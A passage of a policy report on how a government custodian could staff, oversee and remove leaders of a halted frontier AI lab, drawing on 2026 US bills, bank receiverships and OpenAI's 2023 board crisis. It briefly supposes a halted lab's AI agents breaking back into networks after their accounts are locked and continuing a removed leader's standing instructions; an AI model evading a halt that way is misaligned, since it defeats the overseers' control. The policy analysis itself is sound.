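There is much less evidence that governments can do this second job. In the closest public examples, labs let officials test products and their defences before or after release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over that computer. Finding them takes some of the same skills as tracing stolen weights. But OpenAI wanted the testers to succeed, and nothing suggests that any government team has had to work against the staff of a frontier lab.

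The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They have their own offices there, can go nearly anywhere, and move on after several years so that they don't become too attached to the plant. This shows that government employees can watch a complicated and dangerous operation from inside for decades. However, a reactor changes slowly, instruments show whether it is running, and its owner wants to keep the licence. An AI lab's methods can change within months, and an inspector who left research three years ago might not understand them.

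### What the 2026 bills would add

Three bills before the US Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier labs' models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills differ in who would do the evaluations, which would determine how much expertise the government had if it needed to take over a lab.

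Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private firms as independent verification organisations, and each of the largest developers would have to retain one. This would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years. The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

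The Secretary could then suspend the development, deployment or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing it would require a fresh finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost the developer up to $10 million per violation per day. But the developer could demand a quick hearing, and the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. The government would therefore need experts who can explain the danger under questioning by the lab's lawyers, and do so again for each 90-day renewal. The July summary contains no headcount or budget for the new office. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three.

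Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. It also depends on independent verifiers for the testing. The approval process would give an agency a reason to study every important model, so its staff would at least keep up with the technology. But because the approval concerns release, they would learn more about finished models than about how a lab operates.

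The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a custodian would need. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal. The evaluators would learn where the computers were, who ran them and whom to believe. The center could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough to ban fully automated AI research. Checking that a company obeys such a limit is nearly the same job as checking that it obeys a halt.

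Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards, so the details may change. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" but gives no staff numbers. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the embedded evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary could order a lab to halt in the first year but have no one inside it to check whether it did.

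Supporters of private verifiers think government could not keep up with AI. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI policy group Fathom, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, and that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real outcomes, would adapt better than fixed rules. Private firms can also pay more and hire faster than government.

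The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out in June that only about five frontier labs exist, so a government-run service might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. It added that mandatory evaluation by the center is binding only to the extent that the center has the staff and tools to do it. For ordinary safety checks, the choice between government evaluators and private verifiers seems close. For a takeover, the government's own evaluators are clearly better, because verifiers who depend on labs for most of their income would have a reason to stay on good terms with them. The verifiers' knowledge of the lab would also belong to a private firm that the custodian would have to hire. The July version of the FRONTIER Act evidently tries to address part of this danger, since it would have Congress's auditors report every year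 on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Several well-funded companies will probably compete with the center for the same few experts.

Several smaller proposals would help with parts of the problem:

- The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft, would authorise $100 million a year for the center, ten times its present allocation, according to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock nevertheless opposes the draft as written because it would override so many state laws.
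- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the center track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, as the Office of Rep. George Whitesides explains.
- An AI bill from the Senate Commerce Committee has a section on expanding the authority to hire "critical technical experts".
- A framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported.

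*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. A lab employee who quietly tells the government about a hidden project can be more valuable than a dozen inspectors and costs almost nothing, so a reporting channel would be especially useful to an overseer that is short of experts.

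### Ways to close the gap

Higher pay is the simplest remedy, and it should be affordable. Hiring 12 excellent people for each of five labs at $500,000 a year each would cost $30 million a year, less than a third of what the Great American AI Act would authorise. The obstacle is the civil-service pay limit, but Congress has lifted it before, letting the FDIC and other bank regulators set their own pay scales. The Energy Department's contractors also have more freedom to set pay.

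Sceptics point out that $500,000 is still far below what leading researchers earn at the labs, but the government only needs people good enough to notice when one of those researchers is lying. Some would probably accept less than the labs pay. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than leaving a job, but if one in fifty of the signatories were willing to serve, that would be 26 people. Pay can't make up for a job that looks insecure, though, and an agency that fires its director within days will have trouble persuading anyone to give up a career for it.

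Borrowing staff from rival labs would be quicker and would bring in people whose knowledge is only weeks out of date. But they might take the lab's secrets back to their employers, and they would have serious conflicts of interest. A rival gains customers and time from a halt, so its employee has a reason to find violations that aren't there. But a researcher who fears that their own lab will be next may prefer to set a precedent of gentle halts and lenient inspectors. Some would also be judging former colleagues or people they hope to work with.

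American law already limits the worst conflicts of interest that could arise if an oversight body borrowed staff from AI labs. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the usual route for lending people to federal agencies, covers universities, state governments and some non-profits but not ordinary companies. An agency could instead appoint someone as a special government employee, who may work for up to 130 days in a year and keep an outside job. But a federal criminal statute bars these employees from official matters that affect their employer's finances, or their own shares, unless they get a waiver. Someone employed by a frontier lab would therefore need a waiver to help decide whether to stop a rival, because there are only about five such labs and stopping one would affect the others' finances.

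A custodian could still consult rivals' staff, with less danger, by showing them a particular log or piece of code, with the secrets removed where possible, and asking for a written opinion. Asking people from two competing labs the same question would expose some of the bias, though both labs would still gain from the halt. For longer assignments, it would be safer to recruit people who had left the industry, sold their shares and agreed not to return for a year or two. University researchers who had spent time at a lab might be the best candidates, since they are legally easy to lend, but many depend on labs for grants or computing.

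Contractors can supply most of the systems engineers and security specialists. Firms that investigate security breaches do this kind of work routinely and are used to companies where people distrust one another. Contractors have far fewer frontier researchers, and the firms that test frontier models often have the labs as clients. A government that relies on contractors should sign contracts and vet people well before a seizure, which the FDIC only partly did.

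AI tools might change how many people an overseer needs more than any of the factors above. Much of an overseer's work is reading access logs, code changes, chat messages and records of what thousands of agents did overnight. A model can read all of it and flag what looks odd, so a team of 12 could cover what once took hundreds of people. A custodian could presumably also use a model to map a seized lab's network and look for forgotten copies of the weights.

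The best models belong to the labs, which is a problem for a custodian who needs one to investigate a lab. Using the halted lab's own model would be foolish if the danger that led to the halt lay in that model. A rival's model would be safer, but the custodian would have to run it where no data could flow back to the rival. The custodian could also run a model with freely available weights on its own computers, though that model would be less capable. Whichever model it uses, the government needs someone who can spot what the model has missed, and that takes the same kind of researcher it was short of to begin with. The lab's AI agents may also be as good at breaking into networks as the custodian's tools are, so locking their accounts might not be enough to keep them out.

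## Removing executives and directors

A custodian's first staffing decision is who has to leave. The clearest American law on this is the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires the removal of people responsible for the failure but allows others to stay.

### Fault as the ground for removal

The U.S. Code's *Orderly liquidation of covered financial companies* includes among the law's purposes that management responsible for the company's condition "will not be retained". A second provision, *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions*, requires the FDIC to ensure that responsible managers and directors are removed if the company hasn't already dismissed them. Neither provision defines "responsible" or sets a deadline.

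Executives and directors responsible for a company's failure can lose money as well as their jobs. The law is meant to make them "bear losses consistent with their responsibility", as quoted by the law firm Hinshaw in *FDIC Rules Designed to Claw Back Executive Compensation in Receivership Situations*. One way is a clawback, which recovers pay they have already received. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recoupment of compensation from senior executives and directors*, the FDIC can sue for everything a senior executive or director earned in the two years before the receivership, and the two-year limit does not apply in cases of fraud. The person must have been "substantially responsible", meaning that they took less care than an ordinarily prudent person would have taken in the same position, and that this caused a loss that materially contributed to the failure.

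In practice, much depends on who has to prove responsibility. The rule presumes that the chair, chief executive, president and chief financial officer were substantially responsible unless they show that they took proper care. It presumes the same of anyone the FDIC removed for fault, who can rebut the presumption only by showing that they did not cause such a loss. A hurried decision to remove someone for fault can therefore make it harder for them to keep two years' pay. The presumptions do not apply to people who joined in the last two years to help rescue the company. Without that exception, few competent people would join a company in trouble.

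The FDIC plans to remove people in stages. The old board and chief executive go on the first day. The FDIC then works with their successors to find and remove other managers who were to blame, including those in subsidiaries. Former senior executives and directors who are still owed pay are paid after everyone except the shareholders. This order makes sense because on the first day a receiver knows people's titles but very little about what they did.

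After the first day, the removal of executives and directors depends less on whether they were at fault. The FDIC would write its control over strategy and senior appointments into the bridge company's charter and bylaws, which the new board could not amend without the FDIC's approval. The FDIC could also dismiss any of the new directors at will.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank rule does not cover insured banks such as Silicon Valley Bank, but the FDIC had taken over the board's powers there and so could dismiss anyone. On 13 March 2023, three days after the bank closed, the FDIC (2023) announced the bridge bank and added that "senior management has also been removed". This overstated the removals. The chief executive, Gregory Becker, and the chief financial officer, Daniel Beck, had gone, but *Venture capitalists brought down Silicon Valley Bank* (Mathews and Sraders, 2023) reported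 that the rest of the management team was still in place two days later. Becker and Beck held two of the posts that the clawback rule singles out, so the FDIC had in effect removed people by job title.

Their replacement, Tim Mayopoulos, had run Fannie Mae for more than six years after the financial crisis. By Tuesday he was on calls asking venture capitalists to come back, including some who had urged their companies to withdraw their money the week before. One of them told Mathews and Sraders that he wished Mayopoulos had been there five days earlier. A new leader can win back outsiders' trust whether or not the old one was at fault, which is a reason to replace a chief executive even before anyone knows who was to blame.

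After losing their jobs at the bank, Becker and Beck stayed on at its bankrupt parent company until they resigned in late April, when Becker became a consultant to it "on an as-needed basis", according to Reichl (2023), in *The CEO and CFO of Silicon Valley Bank's bankrupt former owner have resigned*. For more than a month, they therefore held the top posts at a company whose interests conflicted with those of the receiver, the FDIC, which was blocking about $2 billion that the parent had on deposit at the bank.

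Establishing fault took far longer. One investor on the calls recalled Mayopoulos saying that the government had found no underlying risk problems, only "a specific set of circumstances" that led to the run. In January 2025 the FDIC sued six former executives, including Becker and Beck, and 11 former directors, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. Lawyers for one of them, the former chief risk officer Laura Izurieta, called the suit against her "outrageous" and said she had given sound advice on managing risk until she stepped down in April 2022, well before the collapse. In October 2025 a judge ruled that the case could go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025).

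A separate case reached a judgment first. A trust that had taken over the parent's claims wanted the parent's deposit back, and the FDIC replied that the parent's mismanagement had cost the bank more than the deposit was worth. The trial opened in June 2026. Sanneh's *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits* (2026) reported that the FDIC argued executives had "gambled" with depositors' money, while the trust accused regulators of using hindsight to second-guess reasonable decisions. The judge had decided in February that she could hold the officers to a standard of ordinary negligence. Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) explains that California law gives directors more protection.

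The FDIC won in August. Legge (2026) summarises the opinion in a legal analysis for the research firm Octus. The judge found that Beck, the treasurer Michael Kruse and the other members of a committee of officers had breached their duties to the bank. They had kept buying long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, although the bank already exceeded its own risk limits, and had cancelled much of the bank's protection against higher rates. The judge put the losses from these decisions at more than $5 billion and found that Izurieta had "virtually abdicated" her role. An appeal could still change the result.

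A court needed almost three and a half years to work out who had done what, and it found fault with many more people than the two whom the FDIC dismissed over the first weekend. The FDIC's choice may still have been right, since it needed the remaining executives and nobody had the evidence yet. But a rule that requires fault gives a custodian little guidance in the first week, when it has to decide who stays.

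### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In September 2008 the government removed the chief executives of two much larger companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while publicly clearing them of blame. The companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), became their conservator with the consent of both boards. Its director announced in *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart* (Lockhart, 2008) that both chief executives would leave but had agreed to help with the handover, and that other management changes would be "very limited". Lockhart wanted the existing teams to stay, and said these individuals had not created the companies' flawed business model. In a statement reproduced by CapEdge, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson blamed mainly that model and the fall in house prices, and said managers and boards were "responsible for neither".

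This was partly a courtesy. In the same statement Lockhart complained of "pervasive weaknesses across the board", and *FHFA's Conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2015), a report by FHFA's Office of Inspector General, later described risky business practices. But the courtesy gave the departing chief executives less reason to fight, and FHFA did not have to prove anything against them.

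The chief executives the government chose for Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae both left within eight months of the takeover. David Moffett, a former vice chairman of the bank US Bancorp, announced his resignation from Freddie Mac after less than six months, as the Los Angeles Times' *Moffett resigning as Freddie Mac CEO* reported. Observers quoted in American Banker's *Freddie Mac CEO Quits as Federal Ties Strengthen* thought he might have been frustrated by how little freedom he had. Herbert Allison left Fannie Mae in April 2009 for a post at the Treasury, and an employee of 18 years replaced him, according to Mortgage Daily (2009).

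FHFA later let the companies' boards choose chief executives, subject to its review, but kept control of senior pay, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General. Government Executive (2023) reported that pay limits were one reason senior leaders kept leaving both companies. Mayopoulos's six years at Fannie Mae show that a chief executive could stay once the emergency had passed. A custodian should probably plan for at least two chief executives in the first year and make sure the second already works at the company.

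The conservatorships were meant to be temporary, but they and the power to dismiss people without giving a reason have now lasted 18 years. In March 2025 a new FHFA director, Bill Pulte, removed 14 directors from the two boards within days of taking office and made himself chairman of both. The regulatory filings gave no explanation (National Mortgage Professional, *Pulte Cleans House at GSEs*, 2025). That week he also fired Freddie Mac's chief executive, Diana Reid, who had held the job for about six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Freddie Mac CEO fired in ongoing overhaul of mortgage giant*, 2025). The company's president, Mike Hutchins, replaced her on an interim basis, as he had filled in before (Bloomberg Law, *Freddie Mac Names Hutchins Interim CEO as Pulte Revamps*, 2025). Fannie Mae's chief executive, Priscilla Almodovar, left in October.

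In a letter published by Senator Reed's office (2025), a group of senators accused Pulte of replacing nonpartisan directors with his business associates and "partisan loyalists", and said they doubted that the removals were consistent with federal law. In June 2026 Pulte also became acting director of national intelligence. Mortgage experts worried that this would delay a planned sale of shares in the two companies, according to *Pulte's new intelligence role clouds FHFA agenda* (Volkova, 2026). In August the administration dismissed a dozen Fannie Mae officials, and an official attributed some of the cuts to the growing abilities of AI, according to *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (National Mortgage News, 2026).

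Pulte may have had good reasons for some of these dismissals, but he didn't have to give them, and courts have very little authority to review what a conservator does. Lockhart used the conservator's power to calm a crisis. Seventeen years later, when both companies were profitable, Pulte used it to put himself in charge of their boards.

### Leaving managers in post under orders

A government can also leave managers in place and give them specific orders. Britain did this with British Steel, whose Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Parliament met on a Saturday in April 2025 and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day. The Act lets the government order a steelmaker to keep specified equipment in use. If the company disobeys, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and operate the equipment themselves. Disobeying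 an order without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

The government sent officials to Scunthorpe, found raw materials and kept the furnaces burning. Jingye still owned the company at the end of 2025, by which time the government had spent more than £200 million keeping it open. The existing workforce ran the plant throughout, but British Steel had a new interim chief executive, Allan Bell, within days of the Act. The Act was designed to work through the existing company, but it apparently worked better with someone else in charge.

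Conditions at Scunthorpe were close to ideal for this method because the workers and the government both wanted to save the workers' jobs, and anyone on the site could see whether a furnace was lit. An order to halt AI research would have neither advantage.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are a longer-running example of managers working under orders. FHFA left most daily decisions to the companies and used letters of instruction to specify some important ones that it reserved for itself. According to the FHFA Office of Inspector General, agency staff attended board meetings and weekly management meetings, and one FHFA director testified that the agency was involved in "virtually every decision". Even so, the inspector general had published several reports questioning FHFA's oversight. The agency's goals also changed with its directors. A 2012 plan called for the two companies to shrink their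 role in the mortgage market, but a new director played this down two years later. Managers who dislike an order can sometimes wait for the next official to change it, and a lab's managers might well expect a halt to end with the next election.

### When the leaders have broken no rule

The Dodd-Frank rule fits a halted AI lab badly. It assumes the company has failed, but the lab might be solvent, growing and within the law on the day the government seized it. A court could ask what an ordinarily prudent banker would have done because there are thousands of bankers to compare with, but there are only about five frontier labs, and their leaders mostly take the same risks. If one chief executive was reckless to train a more capable model, so were the others, and the government would have trouble explaining why it singled one out.

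Trying would also be unwise, because an executive who expects a lawsuit will follow a lawyer's advice to say as little as possible, just when the custodian needs to know where the copies of the weights are. A halt law could instead follow Lockhart's example and allow people to be removed because their position is incompatible with the halt, without finding them at fault or clawing back past pay. It could punish only people who disobey the custodian afterwards.

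A middle course would be to let the government remove executives only if they were at fault, whether or not the company had failed. The Senate Banking Committee's *RECOUP Act*, a bill that followed the bank failures of 2023, would let regulators remove senior executives who do not put proper risk controls in place. A similar rule for labs could apply to a chief executive who ignored the company's own safety limits, as Silicon Valley Bank's officers ignored theirs. It would not apply to one who had good controls but was building something the government had decided to stop.

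The custodian therefore seems to need the power to remove people without showing fault, but Pulte's example shows how easily that power can be used for other purposes. A halt law should at least include three safeguards, none of which would delay the custodian on the first day. It should make the custodian give written reasons connected with the halt, let a court review them within a few weeks, and bar the official who dismisses directors from taking one of their seats.

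The law would also have to identify the right people to remove. The FDIC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations offer a useful definition, because they can count someone as a senior executive based on their part in major policymaking as well as their title. At a lab, this would cover the chief executive, the chief scientist and whoever decides which models to train, even if that person has a modest title. It might spare the finance chief, who would be among the first to be removed at a bank. A lab's finance chief usually has little say over research and knows which data centres the company is paying for.

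It is hard to decide what to do with leaders who are also among the lab's best scientists. Mayopoulos could take over a bank he had never worked at because he understood banks in general, but no outsider could replace a chief scientist who designed the training methods and remembers why the team abandoned an earlier version. The custodian can remove such a person, keep them as an adviser, or leave them in their job under the custodian's orders.

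Removal is the clearest choice, because every employee knows at once who is in charge. But the custodian loses the knowledge of the person removed, who is then free to consider starting again elsewhere. Staff may also side with a popular leader, as many did at OpenAI when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

**Demotion to adviser** lets the company keep an executive's knowledge while removing their authority. Freddie Mac did something like this with Moffett. He returned weeks after leaving, following the death of the acting finance chief, to advise the interim chief executive on the finance division, according to *Freddie Mac's ex-CEO rejoins within a month of resigning*. His role covered one subject and he answered to one person. But Moffett had left by choice and didn't want to run the company again. A lab's founder might use the role to stay at the lab until the halt collapsed, and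 employees would probably keep seeking the founder's approval out of habit.

**Retention under orders** disrupts the work least and suits people whose obedience is easy to check. For example, customers notice if the head of customer service lets the service fail. It is much harder to check whether a head of research is obeying an order to do no research, because a forbidden experiment may be small and look like maintenance.

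Most scientist-leaders should probably stay for a few weeks as advisers and then leave. During that time they should have no access to the lab's systems and manage nobody, and one of the custodian's engineers should attend every technical conversation with them. The custodian could keep the heads of customer service, security and finance. It might also keep a research leader who had openly argued for a halt, but it should check that person's work as closely as anyone else's, because people can favour a halt in general and still make an exception for their own project.

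### Signs that a removed leader is still in charge

Taking away someone's title does not always end their influence. In the Silicon Valley Bank case, the judge looked past the separate legal identities of the bank and its parent. She asked whose policies, committees and officers really ran the bank, and found that it had none of its own that were independent of the parent. A custodian can ask the same thing about a lab and its former chief. These signs should worry it:

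- Managers put off answering an order, then several of them return with the same objection in nearly the same words.
- The old research plan continues under new names, with the same people and the same deadlines.
- The former leader's accounts can still approve code changes or start jobs on the lab's computers.
- AI agents are still following standing instructions that the former leader wrote.
- Regular meetings disappear from the company calendar, but the people who attended them are all busy at the same hour.
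- Staff move their conversations to private messaging groups that include the former leader.
- The former leader, or an investor close to them, is paying employees' legal bills.
- The former leader still has a post at a parent company, an affiliate or a major supplier.

The accounts and agents are the easiest to deal with. In the first hour, the custodian should cancel the leader's access and list every automated job that runs under their name. The rest can have innocent explanations. Colleagues of ten years will keep having dinner together, and a custodian that tried to forbid this would look foolish and lose the goodwill of people it needs. It would do better to pick a recent decision that went against its wishes and ask two employees, separately, who made it.

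## How AI lab staff have reacted when control was contested

No government appears to have replaced the managers of a frontier AI lab, but OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning in November 2023. It took him back five days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

Much of the best evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it did not have to decide why the staff behaved as they did. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, cautions that the documents are a partial record, selected by Musk's side to support his claims. Most of the witnesses also had their own conduct to defend.

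### Five days in November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, including the subsidiary that earned its money. On 16 November four directors signed a document dismissing Altman. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the chief scientist. That evening they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive, which gave her less than a day to prepare. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computers, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman.

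OpenAI's board told Sam Altman at noon on Friday 17 November 2023 that he was fired, and published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By that night the company's president, Greg Brockman, its head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers had resigned. On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to employ Altman and his colleagues, so that they could be filed on Monday morning.

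On Sunday, the third day, the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. It also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever later testified that these talks were very brief and that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles. On Sunday night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he would hire Altman and Brockman.

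On Monday, employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported over 500 signatures from about 700 employees that morning. By evening, more than 700 of the 770 staff had signed, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reported a final count above 750, which would be about 97% of the staff. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed.

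Altman returned on Tuesday night with a new board, on which D'Angelo was the only remaining director from the group that had dismissed him. Microsoft had no board seat, but Nadella and his colleagues spent part of that day vetting candidates for the new board by text message and rejected at least one.

The directors had badly misjudged how staff would react. Sutskever had wanted to remove Altman for at least a year, yet he testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He also testified that he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

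### Why nearly everyone signed

Loyalty to Altman best explains the first departures. Pachocki and the others resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. That weekend, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

But loyalty probably does not explain why almost all the staff signed the letter. Toner said on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that some employees had had terrible experiences with Altman and were afraid of what he might do to them if he came back. Wccftech, citing Business Insider, also describes employees who felt pressure to sign. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff and saying "There's been an evil coup".

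Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, so they had reason to play down his support, but Murati's behaviour fits their account. By several accounts she had supplied much of the evidence for Sutskever's 52-page memo against Altman, and in 2026 she still testified that he had been "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her signature therefore did not show confidence in him. At least one employee, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he refused to sign, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*.

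The staff also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was due to close in early December. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that key employees' holdings would be worth $10 million or more each. A text message from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, suggests that the average employee's holdings were worth even more. Siegler reports in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* that Lightcap put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. Spread over 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, though the earliest employees must have held far more than the newest.

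This money gave employees a reason to want OpenAI restored intact, but no reason to leave. Some told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, partly because they would have lost their equity and the share sale. Money wasn't everyone's motive. Sutskever, who had one of the largest stakes, testified that he was not worried about losing it.

Investors had money at stake too and may have helped to organise the revolt. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to pressure the board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

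The signatories gave a different reason. They complained that the board had offered no evidence for its allegations, and wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care", as PYMNTS reported. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen, promised to investigate how it had dismissed Altman.

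Toner later gave the directors' reasons in public. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, sometimes lied to it, and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety procedures. If the board had published this on the Friday, fewer people might have signed. This probably would not have been enough, because Sutskever and Murati knew more about the case against Altman than any other employees, and both signed.

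Toner also pointed out that staff had heard that either Altman came back at once with a board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. An employee who believed this could have signed the letter because they were worried about their colleagues, the work or the share sale, whatever they thought of Altman. This seems the most plausible explanation for most of the signatures, and Sutskever gave much the same reason for signing.

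Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. On Tuesday Scott publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who resigned. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep it from competitors. He had some reason to hurry because, according to Siegler, the leaders of Google and Meta had been calling Altman and Brockman.

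Employees were already threatening to leave before Nadella announced the offer, but the offer meant the directors could not safely assume that the staff were bluffing. On Sunday night Murati had texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", but the directors gave in two days later.

### The dispute with the Department of War

In early 2026 the Department of War wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic, responded by signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They wrote that the department had considered using the Defense Production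 Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry.

Early on, the letter had nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google, according to The Decoder. By 28 February it had 93 and 573, all confirmed as current employees, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns About Potential Military* (2026). Mr Branding is a minor blog, but its count is consistent with the total of nearly 900 that Fortune (2026) reported on 10 March. By then, employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, had also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

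More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Google's model, Gemini. Another group of tech workers urged Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the department's demands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. In April more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work, ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported. They warned that harmful uses could occur on classified systems without employees' knowledge. The signatories included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from Google DeepMind.

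These numbers are much smaller than the 97% at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI had several thousand employees by 2026, so its 93 signatories were a few percent of staff at most. The signatories also did not face the collapse of their own company.

The protests are still informative because the staff objected to particular uses of AI, not to government authority in general. They wanted their companies to refuse certain work, so some of them might accept a custodian who halted the lab's work. But they would object if they suspected that the government was seizing the lab to get an unrestricted model for the military. That suspicion would be reasonable, since the Cairo Review's overview of nationalisation predicts that policymakers will look for legal powers to get around employees who revolt against defence work. A halt law could address this by barring the government from using the seized models itself,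 except to test them or to keep serving existing customers.

### What a state custodian could do differently

A custodian would have more control over other employers than OpenAI's board did. If the government halted frontier work at every American lab, Microsoft could still offer the researchers jobs, but not the same work. If it halted only one lab, the situation would be much more like 2023, and the government would have to restrain that lab's rivals separately. An American order would not apply to employers abroad in either case.

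The custodian should also reach an agreement with the lab's main cloud company before the staff hear anything. Piedmont Exedra reported from Nadella's testimony that, under its agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft could place 20 of its own people there full-time, and that it will in future be entitled to place one for every ten OpenAI employees. Such people could learn a great deal about a lab's methods, but an order that covered only the lab's employees would not apply to them.

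A custodian could easily improve on the board's one-line explanation. The directors told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to undermine them. A custodian would need the same secrecy, but it could write a full statement beforehand and publish it within the hour, leaving out anything classified. It should also make sure the interim chief executive will defend the decision. Murati would not do so unless the board first "legitimized" it. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own support could decide the outcome.

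But the most important difference is probably that a custodian carrying out a law could not give the staff their old work back. The staff who signed the 2023 letter were asking for something achievable, because the board could reverse its decision. Threatening to resign under a custodian would gain them very little. Fewer staff might therefore make the threat, though more might actually leave.

In 2023 employees could also hope to rescue the share sale by getting Altman back. Once a halt began, it would destroy most of the shares' value whatever the staff did. Staff would therefore have a strong reason to fight a halt in Congress or the courts before it began, but little reason to stay afterwards.

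Sutskever testified about a meeting at which OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. A custodian ordered to halt a lab's work would have to argue to people who had joined to do that work that such circumstances had arrived.

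### Staff who might help

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* is the best public evidence that many people inside the labs would accept a slower pace. It attracted more signatories than the March letter supporting Anthropic's limits, though they came from a wider group of companies.

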